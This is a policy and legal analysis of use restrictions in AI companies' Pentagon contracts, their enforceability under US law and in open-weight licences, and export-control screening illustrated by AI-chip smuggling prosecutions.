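### Using the law as the standard

OpenAI's restrictions take much of their content from existing law and Pentagon policy. Tillipman regards this as the main difference from Anthropic's approach, because it determines who interprets the limit. Anthropic wanted bans that applied whether or not the use was legal. Under OpenAI's wording, a dispute over a use starts with whether the law allows it, and the government is the first to decide that. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the ban on domestic surveillance or limit it to surveillance that is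 already illegal. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published text supports the second reading.

The weapons clause shows how little a contract can add by referring to policy. It applies only where some rule "requires human control". The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As *All Lawful Use* notes, the directive calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and between functions of the same weapon. If the Pentagon decides that little human judgment is appropriate for a particular weapon, the contract may require no more.

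The meaning of a reference to law can also change when the law changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The excerpt supports this only where it cites the 2023 directive by date. Its opening permission refers to "applicable law" without a date. The national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

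*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. If a new version relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI could hold the Pentagon to the 2023 rules only if the contract keeps those rules in force even after the directive changes.

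The Pentagon may be able to set some rules aside without revising them. Hegseth's January memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the memorandum does not mention the directive. A waiver might be enough to lift a contract's restriction if the contract merely points to whatever policy applies, but it would not release the Pentagon from a contract that had adopted the 2023 text as its own terms.

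### Who decides what is lawful

Even if a contract freezes the law it refers to, the government can still change how it interprets that law. Laperruque notes that in 2001, Justice Department lawyers claimed in secret memos that the government could legally conduct dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated the memos as law until the government withdrew them. He adds that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying personal data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. A supplier that agrees to allow lawful uses may therefore be relying on a legal opinion it has never seen.

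Google's no-veto term weakens the supplier's position. As written, it covers only lawful decisions, so Google could still object to an unlawful one. In practice, the Pentagon would say the decision was lawful, and Google would have to prove otherwise afterward. The excerpts from OpenAI's contract contain no similar term, but Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

The June memorandum pushes future contracts toward terms like Google's. It tells national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without government approval. It also orders them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this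 as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that insists on a written use restriction and the means to enforce it now risks losing the contract, although the memorandum does not forbid such restrictions.

### Example: bought location data

A Pentagon agency could buy a year of location records from the phones of several million Americans and ask a model to find patterns in them. Agencies already do something close to this. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* cites a 2021 report that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought US smartphone location data without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court had required a warrant to obtain a person's location data from a phone company, but the agency concluded that the ruling did not apply to data it bought. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase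 of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one per cent of those users were Americans, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the law does not currently prohibit buying such data in bulk and having AI analyse it, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance. Until recently, the labour of analysing the data was a practical barrier, but a model can read every record and, in an example from *All Lawful Use*, give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

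The agency might ask which phones visit a certain mosque every Friday and where their owners sleep, or it might ask for journeys that resemble a known smuggling route.

Anthropic's ban probably covers both requests, because in each the model examines the movements of millions of Americans. Amodei had told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so the company clearly meant the ban to cover lawful analysis. But the agency could argue that surveillance ended when it acquired the data. Under the definition Wittes recommends, that argument would succeed, and Claude could carry out both requests.

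OpenAI's February text would probably allow both requests if the agency's lawyers considered them lawful. An agency that followed any internal procedure could also say that its monitoring was not "unconstrained". The March additions improve on this text by mentioning commercial data directly. The mosque request looks like deliberate tracking, which the most natural reading of the additions forbids. The smuggling request is harder to classify, because the agency could say that it was looking for smugglers and that the other Americans in the data were incidental. It could also argue that records labelled with device numbers are not "personal or identifiable information", although a phone's overnight location usually reveals where its owner lives.

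The answer may also depend on which part of the Pentagon makes the request. If the exclusion OpenAI described is binding, the Defense Intelligence Agency would need a new agreement. Special Operations Command is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion would not stop it. Laperruque also asks whether anything prevents an excluded agency from having another part of the department run the task for it.

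Google's text offers the least protection. It is unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the contract does not even discourage mass surveillance under appropriate oversight. Otherwise, the contract says only that the system "should not" carry out mass surveillance, and Google cannot veto a lawful decision to use it for that purpose.

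### Example: a person who approves every target

Suppose a model ranks possible targets for an air strike and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. Laperruque calls this kind of arrangement "human in loop in name only". His example is Lavender, an Israeli system whose operators spent less than a minute on each target it generated and described themselves as a stamp of approval.

Anthropic's ban would probably not apply, because Amodei's definition of full autonomy requires taking people out of the loop entirely, and here an officer remains in it. Reported use of Claude supports this reading. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside a targeting system built by the contractor Palantir, was proposing targets in the American campaign against Iran. Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare was part of its Pentagon terms throughout.

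OpenAI's contract would probably allow the arrangement too. If an officer approves each strike, the model does not "independently direct" the weapon, and any requirement for human approval is met. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, but the Pentagon decides how much is appropriate. OpenAI has separately said that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies them only through the cloud. That technical argument does not address the case of an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen.

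Of the three texts, only Google's mentions target selection, and it includes "control" as well as oversight. Its literal wording covers the case best. But that wording is advisory and leaves "appropriate" undefined, and Google has no veto over lawful decisions.

A tighter clause would have to describe the human review. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule", arguing that an operator with less time than that can only rubber-stamp. An inspector could measure compliance with such a rule, but an officer who spent twenty seconds on each target would pass even if he never rejected one. A contract could also specify what evidence the officer must examine, and require records of how often officers overrule the model.

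### Should the supplier set the limit?

The Pentagon's main argument for lawful-use wording is that authority over military decisions should rest with the elected government and its commanders, who answer for those decisions, rather than with a software supplier, which does not. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Officials also fear that a supplier could withdraw a tool during an operation.

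There is also a practical argument against such limits. According to The Next Web (2026), which described emails in the court record, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, called the company's limits "just not workable" and wrote that the department makes no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Some of Wittes's criticisms of Anthropic support him. Wittes asked whether the surveillance ban would stop the military from studying where Americans live in an area it might bomb, which could help it to spare them, and whether Anthropic would object to a highly automated defence against drones and missiles. A department with eight or more suppliers would have to answer such questions separately for each supplier's list of limits, much as cloud hosts must when they offer models from several developers.

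Finally, the Pentagon may see the surveillance limit as unnecessary. OpenAI says officials made clear they regard mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. But Laperruque argues that if the Pentagon would accept only "any lawful use", it presumably believes some mass surveillance of Americans is lawful. In the emails, Amodei similarly pointed out that American law permits domestic surveillance, and he thought the Pentagon's draft removed Anthropic's two limits completely.

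The argument from authority is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each operation, but weaker against one that announces in advance what it will not sell, since, as Wittes observes, the government can buy something else. The argument also does not show that existing law is adequate. Tillipman and EFF both think the public should not have to depend on company executives or Pentagon officials for these limits. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle them, because a contract binds only its signatories, who can amend it without public debate.

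Competition adds to her concern. Altman told his employees he expected at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, even a perfectly drafted clause in OpenAI's contract would restrict only the work the Pentagon chose to leave with OpenAI.

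## Whether a restriction can be enforced in law

When a customer breaks a use restriction, the supplier's main legal options are to stop the service, sue for damages, ask a court for an injunction (an order to stop the forbidden use), or sue for copyright infringement. US law requires different proof for each.

| Remedy | What the supplier must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Termination or suspension | A breach that the contract treats as grounds for stopping, after any notice the contract requires | Does not undo past use, or reach a copy the supplier does not host |
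| Damages | A valid contract, a breach, and a measurable loss that the breach caused | The harm usually falls on someone else |
| Injunction | Harm that money cannot repair, and a balance of hardship and public interest in favour of an order | The supplier must learn of the use in time to stop it |
| Copyright infringement | A valid copyright, and copying beyond what the licence allowed | The supplier may own no copyright in the model or its output |

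A supplier that hosts its own model can usually close a customer's account without going to court, and a customer who objects has to sue. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Lawsuits by suppliers are much rarer. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where people had plainly broken them.

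Copyright would be the most powerful remedy if it were available. An owner who registered the work in time can claim damages set by statute without proving any loss, and can sue people who never signed a contract. But breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is a condition of the permission to copy, not a separate promise, and some courts also require the condition to relate to the rights that copyright protects. A ban on mass surveillance restricts what a model is used for rather than copying, so a court might treat it as an ordinary promise even if the supplier owned the copyright.

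### When the supplier has lost nothing

Contract damages are meant to put the supplier in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept its promise. Suppose a police department agrees not to use a model to track people without their consent, and then uses it to follow protesters. The protesters lose their privacy, but the department has paid its bill and the supplier is no worse off, so a court could find a breach and award the supplier only a nominal sum, such as a dollar. The protesters cannot sue on the contract unless the parties intended it to benefit people like them, and commercial contracts often exclude such claims.

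The supplier may have some losses of its own, such as the cost of an investigation or damage to its reputation. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign that national headlines have blamed on the company. OpenAI would have a legitimate grievance, but it would struggle to quantify the harm from the headlines.

A contract can set damages in advance, but US courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the supplier's loss, and otherwise strike it down as a penalty. When the expected loss is close to zero, any sum large enough to deter the customer looks like a penalty. A right to suspend the service immediately is more useful, because the supplier can use it without proving a loss.

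Damages work better when the customer competes with the supplier. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Fastcase, which licensed its database of court decisions to the legal AI company Alexi for a stated purpose. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the data to train and run a rival research product. Alexi has denied any breach. If Fastcase is right, it can at least try to measure the business it lost.

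This gives suppliers more reason to enforce terms that protect their business than terms that protect the public. Henderson and Lemley expect AI companies to enforce their bans on training competing models long before their bans on harmful use. But they think courts are more likely to strike down the bans on training competing models.

### Why AI terms of use may be a mirage

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that developers may have much less legal power over their models than their terms suggest. With ordinary software, a programmer owns the copyright in her code, so nobody may copy it without her permission. She can attach conditions to that permission, and anyone who breaks them infringes her copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI developers own a comparable right in their models.

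US copyright requires a human author, so a model's outputs may not qualify. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture but the machine determines how it is drawn. If anyone has a claim to the output, it is probably the user, and most developers assign any rights they have in it to the user anyway.

It is also doubtful that copyright protects the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. Weights may also count as a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. A developer could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, although people rarely write it directly. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program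 that a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written source. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, likewise describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions".

A developer might instead claim that its weights contain its training data. But it rarely owns that data, and the claim would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work. The developer may well own the software that runs the model, but users can switch to other software.

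The developer's remaining option is a contract claim, which arises under state law. The Copyright Act, however, preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because companies could otherwise use contracts to restrict what Congress left free to use.

Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that it does not override a simple contract claim, because such a claim depends on an agreement between two parties. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court concluded that the site was using a contract to control copying. A developer that does not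 own its model's outputs could likewise fail to enforce a contractual limit on copying them.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X tried to use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts, which X did not own. Judge William Alsup ruled that enforcing the terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable than restrictions on competition. A ban on impersonating real people concerns the purpose of a use rather than copying, and it protects interests outside copyright law. Courts may enforce narrow, specific terms of this kind, especially if they follow *ProCD*. But if other courts adopt Alsup's reasoning, even these terms could be unenforceable.

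Other laws add little. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by misusing access they already have. A customer who tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question has therefore probably not broken the Act. The Act does cover people who break in, and in late 2024 Microsoft relied largely on hacking and similar laws when it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with its AI service.

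The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get round technical protections on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has taken the position that bypassing a model's safety training does not count as doing so. Similarly, a judge held in December 2025 that OpenAI would not break the act by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which website owners ask automated programs to stay away (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A usage policy is also a request, and does not technically prevent anyone from ignoring it.

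Henderson and Lemley want legislatures and courts to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they urge policymakers not to rely on terms of use in the meantime. Like Klyman, they accept that fear of a lawsuit can make businesses comply even with a term that no court would enforce. But such terms can deter people who mean no harm. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, for example, forbid users to remove safety measures and make no exception for researchers who test them. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) discuss penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable terms.

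### Where the argument is weaker

The mirage argument is much weaker when a company or agency signs a contract for a hosted model. The customer has clearly agreed to the terms, and the supplier can withdraw access to the service whether or not it owns a copyright. Alsup himself said he was not concerned with an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Henderson and Lemley also accept that developers of hosted models can enforce their terms in practice by closing accounts.

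A more recent decision also favours contract claims. Reddit sued Anthropic for taking its users' posts to train AI models. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, including breach of contract, and sent the case back to state court. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), the decision suggests that preemption may not protect AI companies that collect online content.

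The ruling came from the same federal district as Alsup's, so it leaves the disagreement unresolved, and it did not decide whether Anthropic had broken Reddit's terms. In this case, the AI developer was the one accused of breaking terms of use. Henderson and Lemley had warned that developers might regret pushing courts to enforce such terms, since many websites now use theirs to forbid AI training. A developer that sues a customer for misuse risks strengthening those websites' case against it.

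### When the customer is the US government

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to contract claims but sends most of the larger ones to the Court of Federal Claims. That court awards money and very rarely orders an agency to stop doing something, except in disputes over who should win a contract. Other federal courts generally refuse to give such orders when the dispute is really about a contract. A supplier is therefore left mainly with damages, which are the least suitable remedy for it when someone else has suffered the harm.

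The terms a supplier starts with depend on how the agency buys. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman explains that when an agency buys AI as a commercial product, the supplier's usual terms apply by default, including its acceptable use policy. An agency that orders through the General Services Administration's catalogue gets the terms negotiated there. In an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement used for research and prototypes, the two sides negotiate almost everything. The Pentagon signed agreements of this kind in 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

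Under an ordinary federal contract, as under Anthropic's Carahsoft terms, the supplier typically has to keep working during a dispute. Tillipman notes that it can claim money later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not cover other transaction agreements, so a supplier with one has only the procedures and remedies it negotiated. A right to terminate may not help much either, because the supplier would use it only after the forbidden use had happened.

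A clause that repeats existing law can still be useful. OpenAI could not normally sue the government for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect against unreasonable searches. But if its contract requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract, though it would still have to show what it had lost.

Copyright does not avoid these limits. When the government infringes a copyright, the owner can seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction. The German company Bitmanagement licensed 3D graphics software to the US Navy on the understanding that the Navy would use a tracking program to cap simultaneous users. The Navy copied the software to hundreds of thousands of computers without using the tracker properly. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that breaking the tracking condition made the copying an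 infringement, but the company received only compensation after the fact, a modest $154,400 awarded by the claims court.

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), contractors challenged the Navy's decision to cancel a stealth aircraft for default, arguing that the government had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The Supreme Court found that judges could not resolve that claim without exposing state secrets, and refused relief to both sides. A supplier might never learn that an agency was using its model for secret surveillance, and if it did learn and sued, it could face the same outcome.

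Enforcement is also harder when an integrator sits between the developer and the user. If an officer used Claude through Palantir's targeting system for a purpose that Anthropic forbids, Anthropic's contract claim would probably be against Palantir, not the government. Palantir could act against the government only if its own contract contained a matching restriction, and it would have to be willing to confront a major customer. A restriction therefore binds the final user only if every contract in the chain includes it.

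### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer see how they use it or cut them off by closing their accounts. The developer then has to rely almost entirely on the licence to restrict use.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are one attempt to make restrictions on the use of AI models legally enforceable. The open versions, called OpenRAIL, let anyone use, modify and share a model if they avoid a list of forbidden uses and impose the same restrictions on whoever receives it next. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with such a licence in 2022. It forbade using the model to give medical advice, which shows how broad these restrictions can be.

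Meta's own licence for Llama incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans military use and espionage. People who share the model have to pass on the agreement, and Meta can end the licence if the user breaches it. Llama 2's licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Llama 3.1's licence dropped this ban but required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama".

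Both kinds of licence have the problem that Henderson and Lemley describe. Suppose someone downloads Llama, removes the licence and uploads the model elsewhere. The next user has made no promise to Meta. With ordinary software, that user would infringe copyright by copying without permission. But if copyright doesn't protect the weights, Meta has a claim only against the first person, who may be anonymous or have no money. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of the original Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

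California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies partly on these licences. It covers AI systems that put hidden labels in the content they generate. A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee to preserve the labelling, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled the labelling. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will work if the licence is unenforceable. But the act also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, and this statutory duty would not depend on the developer owning a copyright.

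### How licence terms get lost

Software developers often drop a model's restrictions when they build it into a product. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that used the more popular models, and analysed the code to check that it ran them. They found 136,375 such projects, which used 6,999 models.

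In one study, 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project's licence that could be assessed broke the terms of the model's licence, according to the study's rules. Restrictions written specifically for AI almost disappeared, with only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with machine learning licences leading to a licence of the same kind. Most projects used permissive licences, which let people do nearly anything with the software. Copyleft licences, which require modified software to stay open, were kept more often, at 25.3 per cent.

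The overall violation rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues arrive at 35.5 per cent by assuming that a project must include the model's original terms, even if the project's own code has a different licence. When they applied two existing sets of compatibility rules, the rate fell to 1.1 and 3.2 per cent. Those rules were made for conventional software and largely miss restrictions on how people use a model, so they probably undercount violations. But 35.5 per cent may be too high. Many projects presumably contain only an instruction to download the model from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence, and it is debatable whether the project's own licence has to repeat it.

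When a licence is missing, the next user may never see the restriction, and a rule cannot deter people who do not know about it. This does not mean that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. Many of these losses would be easy to fix, since Jewitt and colleagues built software that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the violations between models and projects.

Restrictions also disappear when developers adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to change from restrictive terms, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to more permissive ones. This happened even though Gemma's terms require anyone who shares a derived model to include the agreement. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.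 A developer's terms can spread, as they did to the thousands of models that adopted the Llama 2 licence, but they are also easily lost.

### Llama and the Chinese military researchers

The best-known breach of an open-weight licence came to light in 2024, when Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues.

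Meta said that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used its model without authorisation, but they did not depend on an account that Meta could close. Suing them would have been difficult even if Meta's copyright in the model had been undisputed, and no American court could have made them give the model back. The licence let Meta say that it had not approved the work, but gave the company no practical way to stop it.

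It is less clear whether ChatBIT caused harm. Fortune (2024) noted that it was uncertain whether anyone was using it. Meta called a single outdated model "irrelevant" when Chinese companies were releasing their own open models just as fast. This substitution argument was fairly strong by then, since the researchers could have started from a Chinese model instead. Some members of Congress were not persuaded, including Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited the case as a reason for export controls.

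Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to its ban on military use. Other developers have released open-weight models with hardly any restrictions. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not limit what a model can be used for. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August under a similarly permissive licence, with a short usage policy in which it asks users to obey the law. Anyone who downloads them gets roughly the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon later demanded from its suppliers.

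## Screening customers before supply: evidence from export controls

By the time Meta found out about ChatBIT, the researchers already had the model. A supplier can avoid this problem by checking who its customers are before supplying them. Exporters of sensitive American goods have had to do this for decades, and their record shows how well it works. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on most goods with both civilian and military uses.

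### What an exporter has to do

An exporter first classifies its product under the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of sensitive product a number based on its technical characteristics. The number determines which countries, users and purposes require a licence. Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips are classified as 4A090.a, so sending them to China or Hong Kong requires a licence, as the Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox explains in *Criminal Complaint* (2025).

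The exporter then looks up the buyer on the government's Consolidated Screening List. This includes the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for many goods that others can buy without one. A newly created company will not be on any list, so BIS also encourages exporters to research unfamiliar customers thoroughly, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

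The buyer then provides an end-use statement naming the final user and the purpose, and the exporter has to judge whether to believe it. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists "red flags" such as a customer who is reluctant to discuss what the product is for, or a freight company named as the final destination. BIS also writes to some sellers about particular customers and tells those sellers what to look for.

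If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other agencies and can refuse the application, approve it or attach conditions. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The exporter must also file a truthful description of most shipments worth $2,500 or more, and keep its records for five years.

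Finally, the exporter and buyer may have to accept an end-use check, in which an official visits the foreign buyer. This visit can happen before the goods leave (a pre-licence check) or afterwards (a post-shipment verification). The official rates the result favourable, unfavourable or, if the visit could not settle the matter, unverified. Other agencies inspect exported weapons under separate programmes.

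A careful supplier might take similar steps to enforce a use restriction. But to enforce export controls, the government does not need to prove a loss, as a supplier suing for damages would, and the seller may be the one who broke the law. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and conspiring to break the controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

### How often officials check

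BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Officers stationed abroad did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 1,620. They did just over 1,400 the year before, according to a bill summarised by congress.wiki. A related summary on congress.wiki (2025) counted 11 of these officers. If there were 11 all year, each did nearly 150 checks, or about three a week. The bill would place at least 20 officers abroad.

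Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, or about one pre-shipment check for every 565 licence applications. BIS therefore depends largely on sellers to identify bad customers in advance, and uses most of its checks to find out after shipment whether the sellers succeeded.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) shows how weak these visits can be. Auditors studied the controls on Russia and Belarus, which became a priority after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. BIS checked less than 1 per cent of exported items each year. Specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the main guidance on choosing targets. One looked back 12 months for suspicious shipments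 and another five years.

BIS made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in those two years. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, so about a fifth did not confirm that the buyer was complying. BIS had selected these shipments as risky, so the failure rate for all exports is probably lower. But the favourable ratings may be too generous. Auditors examined the files for 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the main database. For seven of them, staff could not find any supporting documents, including the inspector's report.

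The follow-up was also poor. Staff should have added the parties in every unverified check to an internal watch list within days, but they listed no one after 15 of the 94 checks and added another 19 entities only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. In another case, an inspector found that a buyer supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, which warns other sellers, but nobody nominated it.

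BIS told the auditors that it had put more than 815 entities on the Entity List for aiding Russia's war effort and had worked with allies to identify 50 types of goods that Russia especially wanted. The auditors did not verify these claims, and they concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much its checks improved compliance.

More money may help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested about twice its 2024 funding for defence-related work. But Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, noted that a single shipment of advanced chips had cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget, according to CyberScoop's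 *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

### Following one shipment of chips

In October 2024 a Texas businessman, Alan Hsu, bought 60 circuit boards carrying Nvidia H100 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the final user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The Wire China traced the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina to New York, then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong. Hsu later pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

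Investigators could follow a later batch more closely because an employee of a Virginia IT company was informing them. The company's president, Benlin Yuan, has pleaded not guilty to conspiring to break export controls. Fox alleges that the group got the company to store 85 Nvidia A100 chips, worth about $663,000, in its office, and then gave a series of false accounts of what the chips were and where they were going.

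| Stage | Label or paperwork | What Fox reports |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A Singapore company buys the chips from a Massachusetts retailer | The chips ship under the name of a Colorado company, to the Virginia office |
| Storage, May 2025 | Nvidia's labels identify the chips | A member of the group tells the informant to cut the labels off, and replacement labels arrive from Hong Kong |
| New Jersey warehouse, 3 June | "Contactor controllers", made in Taiwan, for a company in Germany | A member of the group had registered the German company from China, and the warehouse normally handles only imports |
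| Air freight, 6 June | "PCIE modules", for a company in Taipei | The paperwork changed soon after agents visited the warehouse |

Agents detained the shipment on 6 June and opened all 26 boxes four days later. None of the parties had a licence to send the chips to China.

Some of the deception was easy to expose. The packing list for the shipment to Germany gave the Colorado address of another company, one that had appeared on earlier shipments. Agents who went there found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. In messages about a different batch of chips, members of the group admitted that one of their Colorado companies was a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and considered building it a simple website. They also wrote out what the compliance forms should say, including that the chips were for computer simulations and maintenance stock in the United States.

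Searching lists of banned names would probably have missed these companies, though a phone call or visit might have caught them. But the sellers' own screening did not stop the buyers in this case, where the evidence came from an informant, or in New Jersey, where a tip had led agents to a larger stock of chips a few weeks earlier.

### When the seller's staff help the buyer

Screening is even less reliable when people at the selling company want the sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the final user. Prosecutors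 say that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed warning signs, and as the purchases grew they put shipments on hold and began audits. But prosecutors allege that Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, worked to lift the holds (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

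The group also allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to count. A security camera filmed contractor Willy Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto replicas before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the three men deceived it. Fortune noted, however, that the company had broken export rules before.

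An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can confirm that a buyer has something in its warehouse, but not that it is the product. The inspector could also turn the servers on or ask for electricity bills, since thousands of working AI servers use a great deal of power.

### Making the seller pay

Customer screening can fail when a seller's staff evade it, as happened at Cadence Design Systems, which sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it was concerned that the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the Justice Department's July 2025 announcement, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary went on supplying the university under another name. A few months after the listing, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues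 to use the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Some staff hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance department.

Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in total, including a $95 million penalty from BIS. The total was roughly three times the approximately $45 million the sales had brought in. A contractual use restriction could not have penalized Cadence in this way, because Cadence itself would have been enforcing it, and its sales staff wanted the customer.

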